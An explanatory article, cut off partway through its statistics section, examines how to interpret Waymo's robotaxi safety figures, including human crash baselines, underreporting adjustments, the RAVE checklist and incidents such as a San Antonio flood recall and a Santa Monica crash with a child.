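# Waymo's safety record and its failures on flooded roads: how to interpret driverless-vehicle safety statistics

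## Waymo's service, its headline safety figures and the terms they use

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs a taxi service in American cities with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo reports that over 271.3 million driverless miles, its cars had 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had in the same places. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car drove into floodwater on a San Antonio road, and The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept it away. The car had detected the water and "proceeded at reduced speed", according to the notice Waymo sent the federal regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Interpreting the 95% figure alongside this incident requires knowing which events the figure counts.

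### The service

Riders hail the cars with an app, usually Waymo's own but Uber's in Austin and Atlanta. Waymo doesn't publish its exact fleet size, so the firmest figures come from its safety recalls, which must state how many vehicles they cover. Waymo files these with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the agency that collects crash reports, investigates defects and oversees recalls. A June 2024 recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), covered 672 vehicles, and the flood recall of May 2026 covered 3,791. Two recalls in November 2026 covered 4,488 vehicles each, which Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, took to be the whole fleet. Dimauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, reported a target of 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027, which Waymo plans to fund partly with $5 billion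 of new debt.

Published counts of Waymo's service areas differ. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) gave 13 in mid-November, and *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) gave 15 a day later. Some of the gap may come from places such as Las Vegas, where Waymo has so far admitted only some riders. The cars are concentrated in a few cities. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) relayed Bloomberg's estimates: more than 1,200 vehicles in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles, 500 in Phoenix, 300 in Austin and 200 in Atlanta. These five places, which supply Waymo's safety figures, therefore have at least 3,100 vehicles, or about three quarters of the fleet. San Antonio had a few dozen.

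Until November, Waymo's cars also used freeways in five areas (the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin). California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred them from the state's freeways on November 11 after cars repeatedly drove into construction zones. Waymo then stopped freeway trips everywhere, so for now its cars use only ordinary streets.

In June, Waymo (2026) said its fleet was driving more than 4 million miles a week. The published totals support this. The five-city count, which excludes the smaller cities, rose from 220.6 million miles at the end of March to 271.3 million at the end of June, or 3.9 million a week.

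Waymo calls these rider-only miles, a slightly misleading name for miles driven with no human driver in the car, whether or not a passenger is aboard. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, even in a quarter that included a record 1,528,823 rides in September. The cars run empty between customers and on the way to a depot to charge. This matters for safety statistics because an empty car has no occupants who could be hurt. Waymo replies that airbags fire whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. This is a reasonable reply, but it leaves open how much of the injury reduction is due to empty cars.

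### The headline figures

Waymo updates its comparison with human drivers every few months on a public web page called the Safety Impact hub. The table shows the three releases of 2026 so far. The number after each percentage is Waymo's estimate of how many crashes its cars avoided. The March announcement included only percentages.

| Release | Rider-only miles | Serious injury or worse | Airbag deployed | Any injury |
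|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | over 170 million | 92% fewer | 83% fewer | 82% fewer |
| June 2026 | 220.6 million | 94% fewer (47) | 82% fewer (305) | 82% fewer (707) |
| September 2026 | 271.3 million | 95% fewer (55) | 82% fewer (357) | 82% fewer (841) |

"Serious injury or worse" covers crashes in which the police recorded at least one death or incapacitating injury. The airbag column counts crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle involved, Waymo's or not. The last column counts every crash with a reported injury, however slight, to anyone, including pedestrians and people in other cars. The categories overlap, so adding them together would count some crashes more than once. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who caused them, both for its own cars and for the human drivers.

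Waymo includes deaths in its other crash categories rather than reporting them separately because, it says, it has not yet driven enough miles to detect a difference in fatal crashes alone. The figure of "95% fewer serious crashes" therefore does not mean "95% fewer deaths".

The "fewer" counts are estimates. Waymo multiplies a human baseline, the crash rate of human drivers in the same areas, by its own mileage to get the number of crashes that human drivers would have had. Then it subtracts the crashes its cars did have. The expected and actual numbers can be worked out from the "fewer" counts and the published percentages. For serious crashes, 55 fewer at a 95% reduction implies about 58 expected and about three actual. The same calculation gives about 437 expected and 80 actual airbag crashes, and about 1,024 expected and 183 actual injury crashes. The largest percentage reduction in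 the table is therefore based on by far the fewest crashes.

When it announced the September results, Waymo (2026) converted the last of these figures into a number of people, saying that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries, and called the data "unequivocal". A footnote explains that this assumes at least one injured person per avoided crash, which is a mild assumption because an injury crash by definition injures someone. "Unequivocal" is harder to defend, because the 841 is the difference between an observed count and a modeled one. Any error in the human baseline affects it, including any error in the upward adjustment for injury crashes that nobody reported to the police.

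The 271.3 million miles come from five areas, with 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. The human crash rates used for comparison cover surface streets but not freeways. San Antonio is not included, so the car that the flood carried off there could not have affected the 95% figure. Nobody was hurt, so the incident would not have counted as an injury crash even in Phoenix.

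Most of this record is recent. Waymo (2023) reported on its first million rider-only miles in February 2023. Late that year, the first paper by its researchers to compare the service with human benchmarks covered 7.1 million miles, and a follow-up in 2025 covered 56.7 million. The total through September 2025 was 127 million, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025), so Waymo's cars drove more than half of the miles in the current figures in the following nine months. The percentages have hardly changed over the three releases of 2026, even though Waymo added Atlanta in June and began driving in harder settings such as airports. That steadiness counts in Waymo's favor, although each release includes all the miles from the one before, which by itself limits how much the percentages can change.

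### The system and the limits on where it drives

Regulators and researchers use the term automated driving system (ADS) for hardware and software that does all the driving within set conditions, with no human expected to take over. The lane-keeping and cruise-control features in cars that people buy are not ADSs because they need an attentive driver. Waymo calls its ADS the Waymo Driver. Two generations are on the road, the fifth in Jaguar I-Pace cars and the newer sixth in vehicles such as the Ojai van. The Ojai opened to all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles in August (Washenko, 2026, *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*).

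In unusual situations, a driverless car can ask remote assistance staff for information. Waymo maintains that this does not make the cars any less autonomous, and cites an outside audit of the program in support. Whether that is right hardly matters for the crash statistics, because they measure the service as it runs, with remote staff included.

The "set conditions" in the definition are the operating domain, meaning the places, road types, speeds and weather in which the system is approved to drive. Waymo can change the domain quickly without changing how the car drives. On the day of the San Antonio incident, it used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude more of the conditions in which a car might meet a flooded, higher-speed road. The November withdrawal from freeways was a larger change of the same kind. A crash rate describes driving within the domain as it stood when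 the cars drove the miles, so a record from city streets is weak evidence about freeways, and a record from mostly dry cities is weak evidence about floods.

### Crash reports and recalls

Waymo's crash counts come from reports filed under NHTSA's 2021 Standing General Order (SGO). The order requires operators of automated vehicles to report physical contact that causes, or allegedly causes, any property damage, injury or death, while most human crash data include only collisions serious enough for a police report. In 41% of Waymo's reported crashes, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, the impact changed the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mph. Comparing the raw SGO total with police statistics would therefore make Waymo look much worse than it is, which is one reason its headline figures are based on injuries and airbag deployments.

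The reports are public, and Waymo publishes the identifying number of each one it counts, so outsiders can check the tally. NHTSA uses them too, and in January 2026 a single SGO report led it to open an investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). But the order covers crashes, so a robotaxi that illegally passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone doesn't appear in the crash statistics, even though it puts children at risk.

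Such failures come to light in other ways, including recalls. A software recall is a formal notice to NHTSA of a safety defect. The cars do not go back to a dealer, and the remedy may be new software or a limit on where and when they drive. For a June 2026 recall involving construction zones, Waymo sent new software to the affected vehicles over two weeks (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). For the flood recall, it first narrowed the operating domain and told NHTSA that it was still developing the final remedy. Waymo owns every affected car, so it had no other owners to notify.

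Waymo's flood recall filing listed 3,791 vehicles and gave the share with the defect as 100%, because they all ran the same driving system. The filing described one incident. The recall's size therefore reflects the size of the fleet, and a headline about thousands of recalled robotaxis doesn't show how often anything went wrong. If NHTSA doubts that a remedy worked, it can open an investigation called a recall query.

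### The record and the safety case

Crash statistics only cover driving that has already happened, so Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether to put a new version of its system on the road. A safety case is a structured explanation, with evidence, of why the system is safe enough to drive without a human. Waymo breaks possible hazards down along several dimensions, sets acceptance criteria for them, and checks the evidence against those criteria before release. It aims for "absence of unreasonable risk", which is a different standard from beating the average human driver. Waymo says explicitly that its crash comparison does not settle whether the cars are "safe enough". It uses the comparison to check afterward whether its method for approving releases works.

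The crash record behind the 95% figure pools every software version since the service began, including many no longer in use, because splitting the miles by version would leave too few crashes to compare. Studies of safety features such as automatic emergency braking pool their data in much the same way. The safety case, by contrast, concerns the version about to be released. A good crash record gives some reason to trust the process that approved the earlier versions, and by extension the next version.

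Waymo goes further and argues that if its system could not handle many of the challenging situations people meet in a lifetime of driving, its crash rate would not be so much lower than theirs. This is convincing for common hazards, such as another driver running a red light, because a car that handled them badly would soon have crashes on its record. It is much weaker for hazards the fleet seldom meets, where evidence of safety has to come almost entirely from the safety case. The flood recall is evidence that the safety case missed something. Waymo reported that its cars may slow but not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road, and the defect applied to driving systems produced since March 2022.

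### Questions to put to a figure like this

Someone who sees a claim of "95% fewer crashes" from Waymo or another operator can usefully ask the following questions, roughly in order.

1. Do the company's numbers and the human numbers count the same kinds of crashes, on the same kinds of streets, per mile driven by the same kinds of vehicles?
2. How many crashes is the percentage based on, and how far could luck have moved it?
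3. Have insurers or researchers outside the company found something similar, ideally with different data?
4. Which types of crash, which cities and which roads make up the average, and does the reduction hold in each?
5. What has the system done wrong that never became an injury or an airbag crash? For Waymo this means, above all, finding out what its cars did when they met flooded roads.
6. How common would such a failure have to be before it showed up in the average at all?
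7. When the company announced a fix, did the cars start handling the hazard correctly, or did they just stop meeting it?
8. How does the operator look for dangerous situations that its cars have rarely or never met, and what does it do to keep them away from those situations in the meantime?

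## Matching crashes and miles with a human baseline

Comparing crash rates requires the number of crashes and miles driven for both the driverless fleet and human drivers. Waymo calculates its miles using its cars' odometers and reports its crashes to NHTSA. The numbers for human drivers are much rougher because police never hear of some crashes and highway agencies estimate traffic from samples of roads. Most of the judgment calls behind a figure like "82% fewer injury crashes" therefore involve the data on human drivers.

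Outsiders can't compare most other robotaxi companies' crash rates with a human baseline. The SGO requires operators to report crashes but not miles, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, an article from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body. Waymo publishes its miles voluntarily. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), a paper on how to measure deployed AI systems, ranks studies that calculate per-mile rates above incident reports alone, but adds that their validity still depends on how the researchers built the baseline and whether the places and driving conditions match.

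### What counts as a crash

The SGO's reporting threshold is far lower than the threshold for police data, and Waymo's sensors pick up very light contacts. Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* describes 20 contacts. In one, the wind blew a plastic sign stand into the car. In another, a driver backed out of a parking space into a Waymo that was waiting for a rider. Neither caused any damage. Only two of the 20 met the criteria for a federal database of crashes that involve both a police report and a tow truck.

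Records of human drivers' crashes are less complete. *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) cites national estimates that people report fewer than half of their crashes to the police. Researchers can deal with this by discarding the driverless crashes that a person would not have reported, or by adding the missing crashes to the human total. Both involve guesswork. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares the types of crash that driverless and human-driven cars have, uses two definitions of a "police-reportable" crash to get a range of estimates. In Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles, 48% of its reported crashes changed the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mph, so leaving those out of a comparison of all crashes could nearly halve Waymo's rate.

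Waymo avoids much of this problem by comparing crashes that are less likely to go uncounted, and its hub uses four such outcomes. The table gives rates in incidents per million miles (IPMM), which is the number of vehicles involved in each kind of crash divided by the millions of miles driven.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes that count | Human crashes that count | Waymo rate | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
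| Any injury | The SGO report alleges an injury to anyone, however slight | Police recorded an injury to anyone, plus an allowance for unreported crashes | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag in any vehicle | An airbag went off in the Waymo or any other vehicle in the crash | Police recorded an airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Airbag in the Waymo | An airbag went off in the Waymo itself | Police recorded an airbag deployment in that particular vehicle | 0.05 | 1.06 |
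| Serious injury or worse | The SGO report alleges a serious or fatal injury, and the police report confirms it | Police recorded a death or an incapacitating injury | 0.01 | 0.21 |

The injury outcomes are based on the worst injury to anyone in the whole sequence of collisions. If a Waymo car bumps another vehicle, which then hits a cyclist, the cyclist's injury counts. This is fair, and stricter on Waymo than counting only injuries to its own passengers.

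Waymo's rate of crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle is 82% below the human rate. For crashes that set off an airbag in the Waymo itself, it is 95% below. So when a Waymo crash sets off an airbag, the airbag is usually in another car. That would fit a pattern of other drivers hitting Waymo cars from behind, since a rear impact seldom triggers the front airbags of the car that is hit. The 82% figure is the better guide to the effect on everyone on the road.

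The fourth outcome uses KABCO, the scale American police use to grade injuries. K means killed, A means an incapacitating or suspected serious injury, B and C are lesser injuries, and O is no injury. Waymo starts with the SGO reports that allege a "Serious" or "Fatality" outcome, requests the police report for each, and counts the crash if the officer wrote K or A. For human drivers, only the officer's grade matters. Waymo's count would therefore miss a crash if the SGO report alleged a "Moderate" injury but the officer graded it A.

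When Waymo can't get the police report before it publishes, it marks the crash "unknown" for this outcome, so the crash doesn't count as serious. Only about three serious crashes are counted against 58 expected, so if two unknown crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall from 95% to 91%. That would still be very large, but a reader who wants to check the 95% can start with the number of unknowns in Waymo's crash file.

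Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, and crashes in which its car was legally parked, either in a marked space or within 18 inches of the curb. Police crash data don't count untouched or parked vehicles either, so including them would inflate only Waymo's figures. But if a Waymo stops without warning in a traffic lane and a driver swerves around it and hits another car, the comparison omits the crash because neither vehicle touched the Waymo. In response to concerns about cars stopping unexpectedly, Waymo correctly points out that its figures include every crash in which someone hits the stopped car, but they still exclude the swerving driver's crash. Human drivers cause crashes like this too, and the police data also miss their part in them, so these statistics can't show whether driverless cars cause more of them than people do.

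### Crashes and crashed vehicles

In 2022, American police recorded 5.93 million crashes involving 10.53 million vehicles, while the country's vehicles drove 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. The second rate is higher because the average police-reported crash involves about 1.8 vehicles.

Waymo's rate can be compared only with a human rate that counts every vehicle in a crash. If two human drivers each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, together they have driven 200 miles and had one crash, or half a crash per 100 miles. But each of them was in a crash after 100 miles. If a driverless car also drives 100 miles and collides with a car from outside its fleet, the fleet's records contain one crash and 100 miles. Compared with the half-crash rate, the driverless car looks twice as dangerous as the humans, although it crashed as often as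 each of them did.

The mistake is easy to make because government summaries tend to give the number of crashes. *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023) lists three published studies from 2016 to 2018 that used rates per crash and also made no correction for place, road type, vehicle type or reporting threshold. One of the three drew no conclusions about safety from its comparison. The mistake makes driverless cars look worse relative to human drivers. In Waymo's current injury figures, it would cut the human baseline from 3.77 to roughly 2.1, and the reduction from 82% to about 68%. It is the first thing to check for when an analysis finds a much smaller benefit than Waymo does.

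Deaths per mile have a similar problem. The United States had 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024, but that figure counts people, and one crash can kill several. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, warn against comparing it with a rate for crashed vehicles. Waymo adds that its rate of injured people per mile would fall as its fleet grew even if its cars got no safer, because more crashes would involve two Waymos, and the same number of injured people would then be divided by more miles. The SGO reports give only the worst injury in each crash, so they can't be used to count injured people.

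Crashes per mile also show differences in safety more clearly than miles per crash. If one driverless car averages 1 million miles between crashes, against 750,000 for human drivers, and another averages 500,000, against 250,000 for human drivers, both have a 250,000-mile advantage. But the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile than the humans, and the second has 50% fewer.

### Where the cars drive

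A national average would be a poor baseline for a taxi service in a handful of cities. Waymo's baseline starts with police crash records and traffic estimates for the counties where it operates, and keeps only passenger vehicles on surface streets. (Freeway baselines now exist too, in Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, but the hub doesn't use them.)

Even within a county, a taxi fleet doesn't drive where the average driver does. It goes where the customers are, which is often downtown, on crowded streets where people crash more. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, five Waymo researchers, devised the correction that the hub now uses. They divided each county into cells of about half a square mile, worked out the human crash rate in every cell, and averaged those rates, giving each cell a weight equal to Waymo's miles there:

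$$\text{baseline} = \frac{\sum_s m_s \lambda_s}{\sum_s m_s}$$

Here $\lambda_s$ is the human rate in cell $s$ and $m_s$ is the number of miles Waymo drove in it. The result estimates how often human drivers would crash if they spread their driving over the county as Waymo does.

A made-up county with only two zones shows the effect.

| Zone | Human miles | Crashed vehicles | Human rate (IPMM) |
|---|---|---|---|
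| Downtown | 50 million | 300 | 6.0 |
| Suburbs | 50 million | 100 | 2.0 |
| Whole county | 100 million | 400 | 4.0 |

A driverless fleet has driven 10 million miles in this county and had 10 crashes, or 1.0 per million miles. That is 75% below the county average of 4.0 for human drivers. But the fleet drove 8 million of its miles downtown, where human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles, and 2 million in the suburbs, where they have 2. Over the same mix of miles, human drivers would have had 48 crashes downtown and 4 in the suburbs, or 5.2 per million miles overall, which makes the fleet's reduction 81%. If the fleet had instead driven 2 million miles downtown and 8 million in the suburbs, the human baseline would be 2.8 and the same 10 crashes would be a 64% reduction.

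The correction has mostly raised the human baseline for Waymo. Using 21.9 million driverless miles through June 2024, Chen and colleagues found that the correction raised the human rate of police-reported crashes in San Francisco from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles, a factor of 1.38. The factor was 1.14 in the Phoenix area and 1.21 in Los Angeles. For serious injuries, the factor was 1.47 in San Francisco but 0.99, almost no change, in Los Angeles. There were too few fatal crashes for a clear result.

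The evidence is fairly reassuring that Waymo did not choose this adjustment just to raise the human baseline and look safer by comparison. The same formula lowered the baseline when Waymo's first San Francisco miles were mostly in the Sunset, a neighborhood with fewer crashes than the city average. The factor rose above 1 only as the service spread to the busier northeast. For an earlier Waymo fleet that drove only in the Phoenix suburb of Chandler, the factor was 1.01, which made almost no difference. Waymo also publishes the miles and human crashes for each cell, so anyone can redo the calculation.

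The correction also changes the final percentage by only a few points, because Waymo's crash rate is so far below the baseline. San Francisco's baseline for injury crashes is now 6.71, and removing a factor of 1.38 would lower it to about 4.9. Waymo's rate there is 0.67, so its reduction relative to the baseline would go from 90% to 86%.

The method doesn't account for differences between roads within a cell. One half-square-mile cell may contain both a fast arterial road and a quiet side street, and the federal traffic data lack road-by-road figures for many local streets. Police also record crash locations imprecisely, which is one reason for not using smaller cells. Chen and colleagues expect that coarse cells, if anything, move the result toward the uncorrected county average. Their human crash data are from 2022. Crash rates vary from year to year, so researchers need to update the baseline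 as newer police data appear.

### Crashes that nobody reports

Some people who are slightly hurt in a crash never call the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, and Waymo raises the human crash rate to allow for them. If police hear of 68 in every 100 injury crashes, the true number is about 1.47 times the police count (1 ÷ 0.68).

Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the baseline of 3.77 falls to 3.77 × 0.68, or about 2.56. Waymo's rate of 0.67 is 74% below that, compared with 82% below the adjusted baseline. The number of avoided crashes changes more. Expected injury crashes fall from 1,024 to about 696, and subtracting the 183 that Waymo's cars had leaves 513 avoided. So about 330 of the "at least 841 people" Waymo says its cars protected come from the adjustment.

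Correcting the human baseline for unreported crashes, which raises the reduction from 74% to 82%, is reasonable because Waymo has to report every alleged injury, even a sore neck, while a human driver with a sore neck may just go home. Without a correction, a nearly complete count would be compared with an incomplete one. But nobody knows the right correction for Waymo's cities. The 32% is a national estimate that NHTSA's researchers derived from police and insurance data and a telephone survey. Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may differ from place to place, and that it is hard to put a margin of error on the estimate. The reduction would be 78% if only 15% of injury crashes went unreported, and 87% if half did.

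The assumption matters more where Waymo's lead is smaller. In Los Angeles, removing it reduces the gap in injury crashes from 65% to 49%. The hub's headline gives only the adjusted figure, but both the total and the Los Angeles figure should appear with and without the adjustment. Scanlon and colleagues' *RAVE Checklist* paper praises an earlier Waymo study for giving readers both versions, with the unadjusted one as a lower bound.

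Waymo doesn't adjust the human baseline for underreporting of airbag deployments and serious injuries, because it has no estimate of how many airbag crashes go unreported. People probably fail to report a few, which would make the baseline slightly too low and slightly understate Waymo's reduction. The airbag comparison is a useful check on the injury comparison because it shows an 82% reduction without any adjustment for missing crashes. But it covers harder impacts, so it can't confirm the 82% reduction for minor injuries.

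Comparisons of crashes with only minor property damage are much less reliable. Waymo's own page gives the share of such crashes that go unreported as 60% in one place and 69.7% in another. California police don't have to send reports of crashes without injuries to the state database, and some departments send few or none. These problems are a good reason for the emphasis on injuries and airbag deployments, and for distrusting any claim, favorable or not, about how often driverless cars have minor crashes.

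### Which human drivers

The human baseline includes everyone: drunk drivers, tired drivers, teenagers, drivers looking at their phones, and careful drivers who have never crashed. Waymo defends this choice by arguing that the basic question for any new safety technology is how it changes current conditions. Researchers judged airbags and automatic emergency braking the same way. It is the right baseline for a city that wants to know what happens when Waymo's miles replace average human miles.

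The human average includes drunk drivers, though, so it is a low standard for a taxi service. In their paper on scientific consensus, Scanlon and colleagues partly accept this. They separate research on the status quo from research on what society expects of the technology, and say that an automated car should do at least as well as an unimpaired driver. They cite Noah Goodall, who estimated crash rates for a "model driver" who is sober, rested, attentive and cautious. Goodall used studies that had recorded people's everyday driving to work out how much more often people crash when they fall short of this ideal, then scaled the overall crash rate down accordingly.

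Waymo has not adopted such a baseline on its hub. To calculate a crash rate for sober drivers, researchers need to know how many miles sober people drive, and official traffic data don't separate those miles from everyone else's. Goodall's method therefore relies on estimates. To match Waymo's injury rate, a careful driver would need an injury-crash rate less than one-fifth of the average driver's, or about a quarter without the underreporting adjustment. That is a demanding standard, since even a perfect driver sometimes gets hit by other people.

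Waymo's cars can also be compared with newer human-driven cars, which protect people better and often brake by themselves. Insurance data allow this comparison, which shrinks Waymo's advantage only slightly. Perhaps the most natural comparison is with Uber and Lyft drivers, who do the same job on the same streets. Waymo objects that no public data cover these drivers' crashes and miles across the full range of outcomes. Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, developed a baseline of this kind for San Francisco with research institutes at the University of Michigan and Virginia Tech, and presented it in *Human ridehail crash rate benchmark*. But it drew on only about 5.5 million miles of recorded driving. At San Francisco's human rate of 0.39 serious crashes per million miles, the expected number over that distance is about two, far too few for a baseline. Waymo's objection therefore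 holds for serious crashes but is weaker for minor ones.

A single crash can be compared with what a good driver would have done, but the result depends on the point at which the comparison starts. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the two-page notice that opened an investigation, describes a crash in Santa Monica, California, on January 23, 2026, during drop-off time at an elementary school less than two blocks away. Other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. A child ran across the street toward the school from behind a double-parked SUV, and a Waymo car with no one at the wheel hit the child. Waymo reported that the injuries were minor. In the crash statistics, this is one any-injury crash, the same as a rear-end bump that left someone with a stiff neck.

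Waymo judges its cars' responses in situations like this against a model of a sober human driver who is already looking at the danger. It calls the model NIEON, for "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict." NHTSA's notice doesn't include any speeds, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose a car is going 18 mph when a child appears 20 feet ahead, and it can brake hard, at 0.7 times the force of gravity. If a computer starts braking after 0.3 seconds, the car hits the child at about 8 mph. If an attentive human takes a full second to react, the car hits the child at 18 mph, because it travels more than 26 feet in that second.

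But a human driver who had noticed the school, the children and the double-parked cars might already have slowed to 10 mph. With the same one-second reaction, that driver would stop in a little over 19 feet, just short of the child. A comparison that begins when the child appears includes the benefit of the computer's quick reaction but treats the approach speed as fixed. Goodall's model driver is "cautious" as well as attentive, and on a school street at drop-off time the caution may matter more.

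NHTSA is mainly asking whether the car exercised "appropriate caution" before the child appeared, given the nearby school, the time of day and the young pedestrians. It is also examining how the system should behave around schools, including whether it keeps to posted speed limits, and what the car did after the impact. Even if Waymo showed that its car braked sooner than any human could have, that would not settle whether the car had been cautious enough beforehand.

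### The RAVE checklist

The Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation (RAVE) checklist, now published, sets out rules for most of these choices. Some of the specialists who met in Washington for two days in January 2024 went on to write it. IIHS's *Researchers collaborate on best practices for automation research* (2024) says the aim was to promote good scientific practice and help readers judge the quality of studies. Four of the 15 authors worked at Waymo and three at other automated-vehicle companies. The rest came from IIHS, insurers, universities and a German crash research institute.

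The checklist has 15 recommendations. A study should follow the "required" items wherever they apply and the data allow, and could follow the "recommended" items.

| Recommendation | Status |
|---|---|
| 1. Match the crash definitions, driving conditions and units | Required, except that matching driving conditions is recommended |
| 2. Aim for accuracy and, in doubt, understate the system's safety | Required; testing other assumptions is recommended |
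| 3. Prefer outcomes that researchers can measure directly | Recommended |
| 4. Justify any adjustment to the data, such as for underreporting | Required; dealing with the bias it adds is recommended |
| 5. Quantify the uncertainty | Required |
| 6. Name and describe every data source | Mostly required |
| 7. Summarize how the two sets of data differ | Recommended |
| 8. Describe the service under study | Required for its location and any human supervision |
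| 9. Explain the method well enough for others to repeat it | Required |
| 10. State the limitations | Mostly required |
| 11. Build on earlier research and justify the choice of analyses | Mostly required |
| 12. Ask specific research questions | Required |
| 13. Keep conclusions within what the study supports | Partly required |
| 14. Take care in extending results from minor crashes to severe ones | Required |
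| 15. Give incidents per mile, not miles per incident | Recommended |

Recommendation 3 comes with a caution about towing. It is easy to observe whether a car was towed, but driverless cars need towing after lighter impacts than human-driven cars because sensor damage can leave them unable to drive. Comparing towed vehicles would therefore make driverless cars look worse than they are. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* lists this among the main pitfalls in the data, along with the empty seats in driverless cars and differences in how companies record whether anyone was at the wheel.

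Matching the units is required, but it is only recommended to match the driving conditions, which changed the baseline by 38% in San Francisco. This is probably because mismatched units can always be fixed, while missing traffic data often can't be. A study can therefore meet every required item and still compare downtown taxis with suburban commuters.

Waymo says its research follows the checklist, and an online appendix to *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) assesses its methods item by item. Waymo's own staff helped write the rules used in this self-assessment, though the rules are sensible and the study was peer-reviewed. Waymo is careful about recommendation 14 and doesn't present the injury results on its hub as results for deaths. A working group is now using the checklist as a starting point for an international standard.

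### Time of day, weather and empty cars

Some differences between Waymo's driving and everyone else's remain uncorrected. They don't all push the result in the same direction.

Chen and colleagues found that Waymo's cars in San Francisco drove 40.5% of their miles between 6:30 p.m. and 3 a.m., compared with 24.1% for human drivers, and relatively few during the morning commute. Police-reported crashes per mile were 25% above the daily average in those evening and night hours, and 34% below it from 6 to 9 a.m. Adjusting for time of day alone would raise the human baseline by 5% for injury crashes, 16% for airbag crashes and 12% for serious ones. Because the adjustment favors Waymo, leaving it out is the cautious choice. Waymo says it does so because the traffic data behind its baseline are annual averages, with no breakdown by hour. The San Francisco estimate had to rely on traffic figures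 from 2016.

Correcting for night driving would, however, strengthen the objection about which humans to count. People crash more at night partly because more of them are drunk or tired. During its first million miles, Waymo had fewer contacts between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., hours when its cars in San Francisco met 65% fewer pedestrians than at other times. Night driving may well be easier for a driver who is never drunk or tired. Raising the human baseline to account for night driving would therefore make Waymo look better partly because other people drink.

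Weather probably biases the comparison the other way, in Waymo's favor. Waymo's cars don't drive in heavy rain, heavy fog or blowing sand above certain limits, while the human baseline includes crashes in all of them. If people crash more in such conditions, the baseline is somewhat too high for the driving that Waymo actually does. Waymo replies that matching locations accounts for many differences in driving conditions, and that its cities get no appreciable snow, so neither side's data include it. Both points are fair, but they don't account for the storms in which Waymo's cars don't drive. Chen and colleagues address the problem more directly. They say that such weather was rare where Waymo operated at the time, that earlier studies differ on how much weather affects crashes, and that no one has figures for how far people drive in severe weather. The effect on the average is likely to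 be small in dry cities, but it could grow as the service expands to places with regular storms.

Waymo's cars sometimes drive empty, which leaves fewer people to be hurt in a crash. Waymo concedes that this accounts for part of its safety benefit, but argues that it can't explain most of it, because the count includes injuries to pedestrians, cyclists and people in other vehicles. Its airbag figures support that argument for harder crashes but give weaker support for light ones. A bump from behind at a traffic light rarely sets off an airbag, but it can give the driver in front a sore neck, an injury that can't occur in an empty Waymo. If empty cars make Waymo's record look better than it is, the effect is most likely in the minor rear-end crashes within the any-injury figure. To measure it, researchers would need to compare Waymo's trips with and without passengers, and the hub doesn't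 split its miles that way.

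## Calculating the reduction and its uncertainty

Each percentage on Waymo's hub compares the crashes its cars had with the number expected of human drivers over the same miles:

$$\text{reduction} = 1 - \frac{\text{observed crashes}}{\text{baseline} \times \text{miles}}$$

The 95% reduction in serious crashes is based on about three observed crashes against 58 expected, and the results for each city confirm the count of three. In Phoenix, human drivers would have had nine or ten such crashes over 92.1 million miles, so a reduction of 89.50% means Waymo had one. In the San Francisco Bay Area, human drivers would have had about 33, so a reduction of 93.86% means Waymo had two. The other three areas have reductions of 100%, so Waymo had no serious crashes there.

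The count of serious crashes has probably been three for some time. Three crashes against about 38 expected gives the 92% reduction in the March 2026 release, three against 50 gives June's 94%, and three against 58 gives September's 95%. If so, Waymo's cars drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026 without another serious crash, while human drivers would have had about 20 over the same distance. This doesn't show that the cars improved. At their earlier rate of three serious crashes in 170 million miles, they would have had fewer than two on average in the next 100 million, with about a one-in-six chance of having none.

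### How far luck could have moved the count

With the same cars on the same streets, 271.3 million miles might have brought one serious crash, or six. To allow for this, Waymo uses the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. It suits situations with a huge number of opportunities for something to happen, each with a tiny probability, where one event doesn't make another more likely. If the long-run average over a given distance is $\lambda$ crashes, the probability of seeing exactly $k$ of them is

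$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!}$$

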